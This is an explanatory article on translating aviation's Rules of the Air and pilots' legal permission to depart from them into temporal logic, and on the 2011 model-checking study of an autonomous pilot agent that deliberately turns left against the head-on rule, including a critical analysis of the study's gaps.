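# Formalizing the Rules of the Air and Justified Rule-Breaking for Autonomous Aircraft

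## The Rules of the Air and a pilot's permission to depart from them

The Rules of the Air are the legal rules on how pilots must fly aircraft. They cover who gives way when two aircraft meet, how low one may fly over a town, which way to turn near an airfield and when a pilot needs permission to proceed. The law also lets the pilot in command, the person legally responsible for a flight and its safety, break these rules when safety requires it. The provision that grants this freedom is a departure clause, and a breach that the law or good piloting allows is a permitted departure. (American law has "deviate" where other texts have "depart".)

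Since 2011, researchers have translated parts of the Rules of the Air into logic and mathematics to check software that makes a pilot's decisions. Such a translation, called a formalization, is precise enough for a computer to check. The first study covered three rules and one deliberate breach. Much of the difficulty is visible in the legal texts, which lawmakers wrote for human readers with a licence and some experience.

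### The legal texts

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets out the worldwide rules in *Rules of the Air* (2024), which is Annex 2 to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation. ICAO adopted the first version in April 1948 and now publishes the eleventh edition. Every rule in Annex 2 is a Standard, the binding kind of ICAO provision, although a state may notify ICAO that its own law differs. The rules apply without exception over the high seas, and elsewhere as far as they do not conflict with the rules of the country below. The latest changes, in Amendment 49, cover topics such as area navigation, radio failure and unlawful interference, judging by Oman CAA's *CAR 180 Rules of the Air* (2026), which incorporates them in a revision dated 26 November 2026.

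States and the European Union put the rules into their own law. The European version is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012*, usually known as SERA (Standardised European Rules of the Air). In the United States, the rules are in Part 91 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 91). The first formal studies were British and used *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007*. That document runs to around 15,000 words plus pictures, according to *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011).

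Under Annex 2, if two aircraft approach each other head-on or nearly so and there is a danger of collision, each pilot must turn right. The British rule of 2007 is the same in substance.

If the two aircraft instead converge at about the same level, the pilot who has the other aircraft on the right gives way. The other aircraft has the right of way, and its pilot must keep heading and speed. Aircraft type takes precedence over relative position, however. Powered aeroplanes give way to airships, gliders and balloons, airships give way to gliders and balloons, and gliders give way to balloons. Powered aircraft also give way to any aircraft that is towing something. A pilot who is giving way must avoid passing over, under or in front of the other aircraft unless "well clear" of it, but Annex 2 does not specify a distance for "well clear".

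Near an aerodrome (the legal term for an airfield or airport), pilots make all turns to the left when approaching to land and after taking off, unless instructed otherwise.

Only some of the rules on minimum distance give figures. Annex 2 forbids flying so close to another aircraft as to create a collision hazard, and it requires pilots over towns to stay high enough to land in an emergency without undue hazard to people and property below, but it gives no figure for either distance. Rule 5 of the British regulations added figures. According to an information sheet from Aberdeen Airport, aircraft flying over a congested area had to stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest fixed obstacle within 600 metres, and high enough to make a safe emergency landing after a power failure. Software with a map and an altimeter can check the 1,000-foot limit, but the height needed for a safe forced landing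 depends on how the aircraft glides, what open ground is within reach and what one accepts as safe.

### Three departure clauses

Paragraph 2.3.1 of Annex 2 makes the pilot in command responsible for flying by the rules, but the same sentence allows a departure from them in circumstances that make it "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". It does not mention an emergency or immediate danger, set an explicit limit on how far the pilot may depart from the rules, or require the pilot to tell anyone. Elsewhere, the Annex requires a report for one kind of breach. A pilot who leaves the flight plan of a controlled flight (one that air traffic control has cleared) because an emergency requires immediate action must notify air traffic services as soon as circumstances permit and state that the action was taken under emergency authority.

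The American clause is 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. Under paragraph (b), a pilot facing an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from any rule of Part 91 "to the extent required to meet that emergency". Under paragraph (c), the pilot must send a written report if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requests one. A pilot who uses this power to deviate from an air traffic control clearance must also notify controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance, according to *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter of the FAA's manual for pilots.

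The American clause depends on the word "emergency", which has proved hard to define. *Legal Briefing*, a column from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reviewed the FAA's attempts at a definition and concluded that an emergency is best described as an "I-know-it-when-I-see-it kind of event". That description is tolerable guidance for a pilot but of very little use to a programmer.

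In British law, the permission to depart from the Rules of the Air is in article 160 of *The Air Navigation Order 2009*, so a formalization of *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007* alone would omit it. The "General" part of the regulations, where one might look first, deals with which aircraft the rules cover, the misuse of signals and the reporting of hazardous conditions. Article 160 makes it an offence to break the Rules of the Air, but allows departures "to the extent necessary" for avoiding immediate danger. The aircraft's commander must then ensure that detailed written information about the departure and its circumstances is sent within ten days to the authority of the country concerned, or to the UK's Civil Aviation Authority if the departure happened over the high seas. British law later extended the same permission to obligations under SERA.

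A departure clause may impose four separate conditions. There can be a trigger, meaning some danger or emergency that has to exist. There can be a requirement of necessity. There can be a limit on how far the departure goes, and there can be a duty to report it. The three texts combine them differently:

| Legal text | Trigger | Necessity | Limit | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 2, 2.3.1 | None beyond "the interests of safety" | Yes, "absolutely necessary" | Not stated | Not in the clause; notice to air traffic services after an emergency departure from the flight plan |
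| 14 CFR 91.3 | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action | Only through the limit | What the emergency requires | In writing, if the Administrator asks |
| UK Air Navigation Order 2009, article 160 | Immediate danger | Yes, through "to the extent necessary" | What avoiding the danger requires | In writing, within ten days |

Suppose a pilot in a left-hand circuit at an aerodrome finds a glider close on the left and turns right to miss it. The test under the American and British texts is whether there was an emergency or an immediate danger, and there plainly was. Under Annex 2 the turn must be "absolutely necessary", which it hardly was if the pilot could have missed the glider just as safely by flying straight on for a few seconds. If the pilot then carries on around the circuit to the right because it is quicker, even though the glider has gone, the American and British limits rule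 that out directly. Annex 2 rules it out only if one argues that each further moment of departure must also be necessary, a step the text does not spell out. Afterwards, the British pilot must report the departure, while the American pilot has to report it only if asked.

All three clauses are permissions, so on their own they would let a pilot keep following the rules even when that led to a collision. Other provisions prevent this. Nothing in Annex 2 relieves the pilot in command of the responsibility to take whatever action will best avert a collision, including the manoeuvres that collision-warning equipment advises. Rule 8 of *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007* places a similar duty on the commander, even when air traffic control has cleared the flight. The law can therefore require a pilot to break a right-of-way rule, and a program that never breaks a rule does not necessarily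 comply with the law.

### An inheritance from the sea

Sailors had a departure clause before pilots did. Article 27 of the old maritime collision rules, as *Maritime Navigation Rules* printed it in 1927, required due regard to special circumstances that might "render a departure from the above rules necessary in order to avoid immediate danger". The U.S. Code (1934) has the same sentence as Rule 27 for American vessels, next to provisions that Congress passed in 1895. The international air rules agreed in 1919 also repeat it word for word, and they refer aircraft manoeuvring on water to the maritime regulations. The drafters evidently worked from the maritime rules.

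The connection between the air and maritime rules lasted a long time. ICAO's table of amendments shows that excerpts from the maritime collision regulations were added to Annex 2 as guidance in 1965 and removed in 1967, together with the Standard that applied them. The phrase "immediate danger" remains in the British order of 2009. It also remains in the current maritime rules of 1972, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, which add the limitations of the vessels to the circumstances that may justify a departure. ICAO's later wording, "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety", covers more situations than immediate danger but apparently sets a stricter test of necessity.

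Maritime lawyers have debated what such clauses allow for longer. Bozzi (2024), in *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, interprets the rule for a ship with the right of way as allowing it to depart from its obligations only when this is a necessary and proportionate response to an immediate risk of collision. The proportionality requirement serves much the same purpose as the limit in the American and British air clauses.

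### Airmanship, and three ways around a rule

The maritime rules also hold sailors to "the ordinary practice of seamen", so a crew that follows the written rules but neglects an ordinary precaution is still responsible for the neglect. Article 160 of *The Air Navigation Order 2009* contains the aviation counterpart, "ordinary aviation practice". Pilots call the underlying quality airmanship. It is the sound judgement and good practice, including knowing when to break a rule, that they expect of a competent pilot beyond the written rules.

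Airmanship matters to formalization because the written rules depend on it without stating it. Webster and colleagues noticed that a rule of the form "in situation A do B" usually has an unwritten exception for cases where the pilot believes that B is likely to lead to some serious problem. No reasonable instructor would teach the rule without this exception. It overlaps a great deal with the departure clauses, but it is a looser test than immediate danger or an in-flight emergency, and it depends on what the pilot believes, while the clauses are worded in terms of the circumstances.

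Some exceptions are part of a rule, so a pilot who uses one does not depart from the rule. For example, rule 12 of the British regulations requires a pilot near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless ground signals indicate otherwise. A pilot who turns right because of a ground signal has not broken the rule. The rule also does not apply if the aerodrome's air traffic control unit authorises something else. The unit has the authority to change what the pilot must do, and its instruction overrides the rule for that aircraft on that occasion. A pilot who turns right to miss a glider, with no signal or instruction, has broken rule 12 and relies on the general permission in article 160.

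A programmer can list the exceptions, because the lawmaker already did. Instructions are harder to program, because the software must receive them, understand them and know that the sender had the authority to give them. Even then, the duty to avoid collisions stays with the aircraft. The general permission applies to every rule and has no list of occasions for using it. Some wordings are borderline. Rule 14 of the same regulations, for example, has pilots land into the wind when no ground signals are displayed, "unless good aviation practice demands otherwise", which is written as an exception but leaves the decision to airmanship.

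Article 160 also permits breaking the British rules as far as necessary to comply with the law of another country while the aircraft is in that country. This exception does not depend on danger and is probably the easiest to formalize.

### Certified aircraft, licensed pilots

This vagueness is not a problem for aircraft manufacturers when there is a person in the cockpit. They show the authorities that the aircraft and its systems are safe, and may assume that a qualified crew will fly it. The authorities assess the crew separately, through licensing. *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) calls the first part "safe to fly" and the second "flown safely".

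The "safe to fly" half concerns failures. Under the European certification specifications that Patchett and colleagues describe, failures with worse consequences must be rarer. A minor failure must occur less than once in a thousand flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. For each function of a system, engineers ask whether it might operate when it isn't needed, fail to operate when it is, or operate incorrectly. A decision to turn right in a left-hand circuit does not fit this scheme, because no component has failed. Whether the decision was correct depends on the glider, the alternatives and the law. In a crewed aircraft, nobody certifies that decision, because it belongs to the pilot.

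Without a pilot, software makes the decision, and neither of the two systems fully covers it. The software is part of the vehicle, so the manufacturer is responsible for it, but the analysis of vehicles does little to assess the kind of choice it makes. Licensing assesses such choices only in people. Patchett and colleagues also describe a practical deadlock in which designers want clear requirements before they build an unmanned aircraft, and regulators want an aircraft to examine before they write the requirements. At the time of the first studies, British policy required unmanned aircraft to meet at least the safety and operational standards of manned ones. This principle is sensible, but it doesn't specify how to compare a program with a licensed pilot.

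Webster and colleagues proposed starting from the Rules of the Air, because pilots have to follow them and they are at least written down. A proof that the software's choices conform to the rules would give a regulator some evidence, though they were careful to say it would not be sufficient on its own. Such a proof also leaves out part of what a pilot's licence certifies, which is the airmanship to depart from those same rules. The clauses that permit departure give that permission to a pilot in command, who is a person. Regulators separately took up the legal question of who holds it when nobody is aboard.

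### Temporal logic and model checking

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with operators for time. The symbol □ means "always, from now on" and ◇ means "eventually". The arrow → is implication, "if … then", ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and". A simple version of the converging rule would be:

□(trafficOnRight → giveWay)

The formula □(trafficOnRight → giveWay) means that at every moment, if there is converging traffic on the right, the aircraft gives way. A formula used to check a system is called a property. The position of the box matters, as Webster and colleagues point out for the general case. The formula trafficOnRight → □giveWay would mean that an aircraft with traffic on its right at the outset must keep giving way for the rest of the flight. An implication is also true whenever its "if" part is false, so an aircraft that never meets any traffic, such as one parked in a hangar, satisfies the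 rule.

Adding a departure looks easy:

□((trafficOnRight ∧ ¬danger) → giveWay)

The formula "the aircraft must give way unless there is danger" specifies only when the aircraft may depart from the rule. Once danger is true, the formula places no requirement on the aircraft, so a program that turned towards the traffic would satisfy it. To express necessity, a formula must refer to the manoeuvres the aircraft did not fly and state that none of the lawful ones was safe. A formula about a single run of events cannot do that unless the designer adds a proposition such as noLawfulEscape, and another part of the system must then work out when that proposition is true. Expressing a limit on the departure requires a way to rank departures from smaller to larger. The duty to report is the easiest to express, as □(departed → ◇reported), but ◇ sets no deadline, whereas the British order allows ten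 days.

Model checking automatically explores every possible run of a program, or of a simplified model of one, to see whether a property always holds. If the property fails, the checker returns a run that violates it. Suppose a small program gives way to traffic on the right but ignores its traffic sensor while it is processing a radio message. A test pilot might fly it for weeks without traffic appearing during a message. A model checker tries the message before the traffic, after it and at the same time, finds the overlap and prints the sequence. Testing only samples the possible behaviour, as Patchett and colleagues note, and offers no guarantee about the rest.

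A model checker's guarantee covers only what it explored. If it explored a model of the software, someone still has to show that the model matches the real software. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, prefer to check the program itself, using a modified Java virtual machine that can back up and try each alternative. This avoids doubt about whether the model matches the software, but it is typically much slower.

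### Rational agents and what they believe

The programs that Dennis and colleagues check in this way are rational agents, which make decisions in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions that a checker can inspect. A belief here is an item in a data store, such as runwayOccupied, that the program has added on the basis of its sensors or messages. A goal is something the agent is to bring about, and an intention is a goal for which it has selected a plan. An agent on approach might have the goal of landing and a plan to abandon the approach, climb and fly another circuit if it believes the runway is occupied. Anyone who asks afterwards why the aircraft climbed away can look up the belief and the plan. Dennis and colleagues think this is important for certification and for reporting after an accident or a near miss, and it would presumably help with the written report that the British order requires.

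To state properties about such a program, they add operators to temporal logic. The main one is B, for belief: B(p) means that the agent believes p. A property of an agent on approach could then be:

□(B(runwayOccupied) → ¬B(landing))

Under the formula, whenever the agent believes that the runway is occupied, it does not believe that it is landing. The formula does not include whether the runway is actually occupied.

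The traditional safety property, □¬bad, means that nothing bad ever happens, and proving it requires a model of the aircraft, the weather and all other air traffic. Dennis and colleagues deliberately replace it with □B(¬bad), which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They argue that a detailed model of the real world hides its assumptions from users, and that software replacing a pilot should be judged by whether it makes the decisions a human would make with the same information. The negation must be inside the belief operator, because the weaker formula □¬B(bad), in which the agent never believes that something bad is happening, holds even for an agent whose sensors are dead and which has no beliefs about traffic.

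The drawback is that B(p) can be true while p is false. Dennis and colleagues describe an agent's beliefs as possibly incomplete and possibly incorrect, and their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects on the world. If a radar misses a glider, the agent may believe the sky is clear, satisfy every property proved about it, and still fly into the glider.

An agent can also break a rule unnecessarily because a faulty sensor reports traffic that does not exist and the agent believes there is danger. A property with B(danger) as its trigger would count that as a permitted departure. Article 160 of the British order, however, refers to avoiding immediate danger and does not mention belief. A court might well forgive a human pilot an honest mistake, but using B(danger) as the trigger settles that question in advance in the software's favour.

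## 2011: three rules checked against an autonomous pilot, and one deliberate breach

The first study appeared in the proceedings of SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference held in Naples in September 2011. Webster and colleagues, at the University of Liverpool and the Virtual Engineering Centre in Daresbury, consulted researchers at BAE Systems about what an unmanned aircraft's decision-making software looks like. They formalized three rules, wrote two versions of the software and checked both against all three. Then they changed the second version to sometimes break one rule on purpose, so they had to decide what counts as correct behaviour for such a program.

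### Choosing the rules

The three rules, out of some 15,000 words, were these:

- **Head-on rule.** Two aircraft that meet head-on, with danger of collision, must each turn right.
- **Aerodrome rule.** An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- **Taxi rule.** An aircraft must not taxi on an aerodrome's apron or manoeuvring area (roughly, its parking area, taxiways and runways) without permission.

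Webster and colleagues wanted rules that matter on an ordinary flight of a powered unmanned aircraft, from taxiing out to landing. The head-on rule let them study how software avoids traffic, and the taxi rule let them study partial autonomy, in which the aircraft acts on its own but asks a human before certain steps. They left out rules with specific heights and distances because they did not intend to model that much detail. They also postponed rules that depend on ideas such as likelihood, knowledge, expectation or the other pilot's intention, although they returned to intention later in the same paper.

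They also looked for rules that might conflict. Suppose an aircraft in a left-hand circuit is about to turn when another aircraft appears head-on. The aerodrome rule requires any turn to be to the left, but the head-on rule requires a turn to the right. The British regulations do not specify which rule prevails. They expressly make the rule on converging aircraft subject to the head-on rule, but do not do the same for the aerodrome rule. Any pilot would avoid the other aircraft first and deal with the circuit afterwards, but a programmer has to write that priority down.

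Choosing clear rules was reasonable for a first attempt, but it limits what the results show about the other rules. The researchers concluded only that the method looked feasible for "at least some" of the Rules of the Air.

### The reactive version

The first version of the software is reactive, meaning it responds to situations without reasoning about them. A typical line would be "if an aircraft is approaching head-on, turn right". Webster and colleagues wrote it in PROMELA, a language for describing processes that run at the same time and exchange messages, and checked it with SPIN, the model checker for that language.

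The model has four processes. The Executive makes the pilot's decisions. A sensor unit alerts it to traffic ahead and reports when the traffic has passed. A navigation manager notifies it when the aircraft needs a new heading, and an air traffic control process grants or refuses permission to taxi. The Executive records the phase of flight in a variable called state. On a head-on warning, it sets state to EmergencyAvoid and another variable, direction, to Right. Once the traffic has passed, it resumes whatever it was doing before, such as a left turn.

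The model does not simulate a physical environment, so the sensor unit and the navigation manager send their messages at arbitrary moments. This suits model checking because SPIN then tries every order in which the messages could arrive, including some that real traffic would rarely produce. The proof covers only how the Executive responds to messages, not whether a right turn actually misses the other aircraft.

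The three formulas were:

□(objectIsApproaching → direction = Right)

□((changeHeading ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise) → ¬(direction = Right))

□(state = TaxiingToRunwayHoldPosition → haveATCTaxiClearance)

SPIN found that the model satisfied all three, and each check took milliseconds.

Each formula is simpler than the rule it formalizes. The head-on rule applies only when there is danger of collision, but its formula has no separate term for danger, so objectIsApproaching must cover both the geometry and the risk. The taxi formula covers only taxiing to the runway, and it accepts only air traffic control's clearance, whereas the British rule also lets the person in charge of the aerodrome give permission. The aerodrome formula forbids right turns but does not require left turns.

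### Exceptions as extra conditions

Two conditions in the aerodrome formula, ¬toldOtherwise and ¬objectIsApproaching, are exceptions. They look alike in the formula but have different origins in the law.

The condition ¬toldOtherwise mostly represents exceptions that the lawmaker wrote into the rule. Webster and colleagues used toldOtherwise for anything that could "tell" the aircraft to turn right, such as ground signals, an air traffic controller or the pattern of traffic at the aerodrome. But the British regulations treat the pattern of traffic as a separate duty, under which a pilot must conform to the pattern that other aircraft have formed or keep clear of it. If everyone else is circling to the right and there is no signal or instruction, a pilot who joins them obeys that duty and breaks the rule on left turns. In the model there is no breach, because the other aircraft have "told"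 the newcomer to turn right. Plenty of pilots might agree with that reading, but it is an interpretation of the law, and the variable's name obscures it. The variable also doesn't record who told the aircraft to turn right or whether they had the authority to do so.

The condition ¬objectIsApproaching has no counterpart in the text of the aerodrome rule. The researchers added it so that avoiding a collision would take priority over the circuit. A lawyer could treat the resulting right turn as a case of the head-on rule prevailing over the aerodrome rule, or as a departure under article 160 of *The Air Navigation Order 2009*. On the second reading, the commander must give the authorities a written report. The formula treats a right turn to avoid traffic the same as a right turn at a controller's request. This is adequate for checking whether the aircraft complied, but not for determining whether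 anyone has to report the turn.

Writing the exception this way avoids one weakness of a general "unless there is danger" clause, which would let an aircraft in danger do anything. When an object approaches, the head-on formula immediately replaces the aerodrome formula and determines the aircraft's direction. There is no gap because the researchers knew which rule should take over.

That takes work for every pair of rules that might clash. Three rules make three pairs, while the 2014 follow-up, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, gave examples of 23 properties, which make 253. Most pairs will never conflict, but somebody has to check them to establish that.

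### A sensor that misses one aircraft in twenty

*Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a technical report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues from the same project, also checks the rules in PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities. With a perfect sensor, the model satisfied all three rules with probability 1. With a 95% accurate sensor, when an object approached head-on, the Executive had a 0.95 probability of switching to EmergencyAvoid, which always produces a right turn, and a 0.05 probability of continuing in normal flight.

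PRISM calculated a probability of 0.867 that, throughout a run of the model, the aircraft is in EmergencyAvoid whenever an object is approaching.

The report does not explain why the answer is lower than 0.95, but the likely reason is the word "whenever". A run satisfies the property only if the aircraft responds to every approach in it. With one approach per run the answer would be 0.95, with two it would be 0.95², or about 0.90, and with three about 0.86. A figure of 0.867 would be expected if runs differ in length and many contain several encounters. It is therefore a success rate per run, and the rate per encounter is still 95%.

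Webster and colleagues saw this kind of number as useful for certification. In principle it is, but certification limits are rates per flight hour, so one would also need to know how many hours a run represents and how often aircraft meet head-on. The model includes neither figure.

They modelled missed aircraft but not false alarms, which they considered less of a problem for this rule. An aircraft that turns right because of a false alarm still complies with the head-on rule. In a left-hand circuit, however, it would also be turning against the traffic, and the exception in the aerodrome formula would allow the turn if objectIsApproaching records what the sensor reports.

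This kind of score also penalizes every failure to turn right, so an aircraft that deliberately turned left for a good reason would lose the same marks as one that never detected the traffic.

### The agent version

The second version of the software is a rational agent in Gwendolen, a programming language for agents that people intend to verify. The Executive now consists of 44 plans (an earlier version, in the technical report, had 36). Each plan has a trigger, a guard and a list of steps. The trigger is an event, such as a new belief or goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's current beliefs, and the agent carries out the steps only if the guard is true. At the start of the mission, the agent believes that it is waiting at the ramp, and its only goal is to run the startup procedure.

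The researchers turned the sensor unit, the navigation manager and air traffic control into ordinary Java code around the agent, partly so that they could later replace this code with a flight simulator. They used the model checker AJPF, which checks the agent program itself. Checking one rule now took minutes or hours instead of milliseconds, but the researchers could state properties about the agent's beliefs.

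The three formulas became:

□(B(objectIsApproaching) → B(direction(right)))

□((B(changeHeading) ∧ B(nearAerodrome) ∧ ¬B(toldOtherwise)) → ¬B(direction(right)))

□(B(taxiing) → B(taxiClearanceGiven))

The agent satisfied all of them. The ¬B in front of toldOtherwise is cautious because an agent that misses a controller's message does not believe that anyone has told it otherwise, so it must keep avoiding right turns.

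The aerodrome formula no longer includes the exception for approaching objects, and the paper does not comment on this. If the agent believed at the same time that an object was approaching, that it should change heading and that it was near an aerodrome, with no instruction to the contrary, the head-on formula would require it to believe that its direction was right, while the aerodrome formula would forbid that belief. Since AJPF verified both formulas, the agent can never hold that combination of beliefs. Presumably it adds the belief changeHeading only after it has decided to act on the navigation manager's request. Avoidance still takes priority over navigation, but this priority is now in the program rather than the specification, so a regulator reading only the formulas would not see it.

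The order in which the agent records its beliefs also matters for the head-on formula. In Webster and colleagues' printed plan for handling an approaching object, the agent first replaces its old direction with "right", then records that it is in emergency avoidance, and only then adds the belief objectIsApproaching. It has already been told of the traffic by a message from the sensor unit, which it stores under a different name. An agent that received this message but did not act on it might therefore never acquire the belief objectIsApproaching, and the formula would be true only because its condition was never met. Some other plan among the 44 may rule this out. A formula that started from the sensor unit's message would have been a stronger test.

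To see whether the method was useful, the researchers planted a typical programming error. In the correct program, an agent facing both an approaching object and a request for a new heading handles the object and leaves the heading for later. The faulty program did both, one after the other, so near an aerodrome the agent began a right turn to avoid the traffic and then turned left to navigate. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on property.

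A model checker cannot find a mistake in the formula it is given. The technical report's taxi formula, □(B(taxiing) → ¬B(taxiClearanceGiven)), has a stray negation, so an agent that satisfied it would taxi only when it did not believe it had clearance. This is almost certainly a misprint, and the conference paper has the correct version. But if someone had entered the misprinted formula into AJPF, the tool would have checked it just as it would the correct one. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that people would need to validate the properties as well as the model.

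### The left turn

The agent had always turned right for oncoming traffic, but Webster and colleagues then considered a case in which that would be a mistake. Another aircraft approaches head-on and drops its left wing, which suggests that it is about to turn left. Its left is the agent's right, so if the agent turns right, as the rule requires, both aircraft move to the same side and a collision becomes much more likely. The researchers argue that a rational pilot would turn left.

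To reproduce this, they rewrote the sensor unit so that it could add to its message "object approaching head-on" that the object intended to go left. They gave the agent several new plans that use this information. If the agent believes the other aircraft intends to turn left, it turns left. If it believes the other aircraft intends to turn right, it turns right, and if it doesn't know, it follows the rule and turns right.

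The old head-on property is false for this agent, because there are now runs in which an object approaches and the agent goes left. The researchers therefore replaced it with three properties, one for each case. They print the formula for an intended right turn:

□((B(objectIsApproaching) ∧ B(intention(right))) → B(direction(right)))

They describe the other two only as similar. On the same pattern, they would be:

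□((B(objectIsApproaching) ∧ B(intention(left))) → B(direction(left)))

□((B(objectIsApproaching) ∧ B(intention(unknown))) → B(direction(right)))

The agent satisfied all three, along with the aerodrome and taxi properties. This appears to have been the first time anyone specified a deliberate breach of a rule of the air and verified a program against the specification.

The researchers decided how the agent should behave, changed the program, found that the old property no longer fitted and wrote new ones that did. Verification then showed that the program behaves as they decided in every run, and the planted error showed that this check is useful. Verification does not show that their decision was correct. The paper supports that decision only with the argument about the rational pilot, without accident records or a survey of pilots.

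### Required, permitted and safe

Under this pattern, the formula for an intended left turn requires the agent to turn left. Article 160 only permits a departure, and a human pilot who saw the wing drop could also climb, descend or slow down. An agent that climbed straight ahead would violate the new property, even if climbing was the safest option.

Could one write a permission instead? The obvious way is to switch off the head-on rule when the other aircraft intends to go left:

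□((B(objectIsApproaching) ∧ ¬B(intention(left))) → B(direction(right)))

This has the same weakness as the "unless there is danger" clause, since it would also let the agent turn right, into the other aircraft's path. Temporal logic of this kind has no symbol for "may". An action is permitted if no formula rules it out, so permitting the sensible manoeuvre also permits the foolish ones. Requiring the left turn was probably the better of the two options. A more faithful property would require the agent to keep the aircraft apart by some manoeuvre, but stating that needs positions, speeds and turn rates, which neither model contains.

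The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) includes a permissive exception in its rules. Under MAA's *RA 2307*, military pilots who meet head-on should turn right "unless to do so would force a crossing of flight paths". A draft revision, MAA's *RA 2307* (2025), keeps this exception, but the corresponding civil rule, CAA's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way*, does not have one. With the oncoming aircraft banking to its left, a right turn would force a crossing, so a military pilot could decline to turn right without breaking any rule. The military wording does not say what to do instead. The exception depends on where the two flight paths will go, while the Liverpool formula depends on what the agent believes the other pilot intends. These conditions are close in practice, because predicting the other aircraft's path requires some guess about what its pilot will do.

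That guess is the weakest part of the 2011 proof. A wing can drop because of a gust, or because the pilot is correcting a small drift or looking for traffic below. Identifying the cause takes airmanship, and in the model this happens in the sensor unit, outside the program that AJPF verified. The Executive just receives a message that the object intends to go left. If the message is wrong, the property still holds even though the agent turns left in front of an aircraft that was flying straight or about to turn right.

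### The other pilot has the same rule

Even a correct message can go out of date. Suppose the agent is flying north and the other aircraft is flying south. The southbound pilot starts a left turn, towards the east. The agent detects this and turns left, towards the west, which is correct at that moment. The southbound pilot then sees the agent, remembers that the head-on rule requires a right turn, and reverses towards the west. Both aircraft are now turning west, and only the southbound pilot is following the rule.

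None of the three formulas is violated. If the agent keeps its old belief about the intention, it must keep turning left, and it does. The published code suggests the agent would keep that belief, because the plan that takes account of an intended left turn applies only in normal flight, and the published plan for avoiding traffic first ends normal flight. If some other plan does update the belief, the property requires the agent to reverse to the right, with less room than before. Whether that is enough room depends on the speeds and distances.

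The case shows that the head-on rule does more than tell one pilot which way to turn. It lets two pilots who cannot talk to each other choose manoeuvres that fit together:

| | Other aircraft turns to its right | Other aircraft turns to its left |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent turns right** | They move apart | They move to the same side |
| **Agent turns left** | They move to the same side | They move apart |

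A rule that everyone must turn left would work just as well as a rule that everyone must turn right, as long as everyone knew it. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, in which each side mainly needs its choice to match the other's. Cannell (1981), in *Collision Avoidance as a Game of Co-ordination*, treated the rules for ships as such a problem and called for a formal statement of the criteria that a successful rule of the road must meet.

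On this view, the left turn has a disadvantage that the Liverpool argument leaves out. A pilot who departs from the rule gives up the best available prediction, that the other pilot will turn right. The dropped wing is evidence against that prediction, and sometimes it will be strong enough to outweigh the chance that the other pilot notices the mistake and corrects it as the rule prescribes. Non-standard turns do happen. *Collision Avoidance Behaviour and Uncertainty* (Riek, 1978) reported that test subjects in a navigation experiment made many left turns when they used radar and a collision avoidance system, and went on to study the confusion this might cause.

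Six months before the Liverpool paper, Narkawicz and Muñoz (2011) of NASA published a theory of this side of the problem in *State-Based Implicit Coordination and Applications*. They used the head-on rule as an example of a decision rule that depends only on the geometry of an encounter. In their terms, aircraft are implicitly coordinated if they take complementary actions without negotiating. Coordination is a property of a pair of aircraft, each running its own algorithm, and the researchers warn that an algorithm that is safe when paired with a copy of itself may not be safe when paired with a different one.

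The left-turning agent may not be safe even against a copy of itself. Two of them could meet near an aerodrome just after the northbound one has started a left turn for navigation, in line with the aerodrome rule. The southbound one receives the message that the other intends to go left, so it turns left, towards the east. At the same moment, the northbound one receives its own head-on warning, while the other's intention is still unknown. Avoidance takes priority over navigation, so it abandons the left turn and turns right, also towards the east. Both agents have satisfied all their properties, but they are heading into the same airspace. If they then updated their beliefs at the same pace, both would switch to the west, like two people trying to pass in a corridor.

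AJPF could not have found this case, because the model contains only one agent. The oncoming aircraft is represented only by messages from the sensor unit and never reacts to the agent. A model with two Executives and a simple representation of left and right might have exposed the problem, though checking it would have taken longer.

### The appeal to airmanship

Webster and colleagues anticipate the objection that they have verified an aircraft that breaks the law. They reply that the left turn does not conflict with the Rules of the Air in practice, because a human pilot would be expected to do something similar. They write that all the rules are subject to interpretation through airmanship, and that a pilot must sometimes disobey the strict rules to stay safe.

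The left turn can be defended in two ways, with different legal results. If the head-on rule is read in light of airmanship, the turn complies with it and there is nothing to report. If the pilot disobeyed the rule for safety's sake, the turn is a departure and, under British law, must meet the conditions of article 160. The paper does not mention article 160, although it cites a Civil Aviation Authority compilation whose title covers both the Order and the regulations. The second defence seems stronger, because the British head-on rule is mandatory for "each" aircraft and has no exception for good practice. The lawmakers evidently knew how to write such an exception, since the rule on landing direction has one.

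The left turn in the formulas, judged as a departure from the rules, meets only part of what the law requires. The trigger in the formulas is the agent's belief that an object is approaching and intends to go left. That belief is a reasonable stand-in for immediate danger in this one situation, but it is still a belief, and it does not depend on how close the other aircraft is. An agent that reacted to a dropped wing ten miles away would satisfy the property as well as one that reacted at half a mile.

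The formalization omits necessity, because no formula compares the left turn with a climb, a descent or any other lawful way out. It also sets no limit on the departure. The formula applies for as long as the agent holds the two beliefs, and it would allow a gentle turn or a violent one. The reactive model did return to its previous course once the traffic had passed, but the researchers programmed that behaviour and did not state it as a property.

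The formulas also omit the duty to report, although with one more plan the agent could have sent the operator a message stating its belief about the other aircraft's intention.

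## 2012: the 500-foot rule and the need for a model of the physical world

Whether a turn avoids a collision depends on the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, which the 2011 models did not include. They represented an intruder (the usual word for the other aircraft in an encounter) only as messages from the sensor unit. No variable in the program held a distance, so a rule such as "stay 500 feet away" could not be written as a formula over the program's variables.

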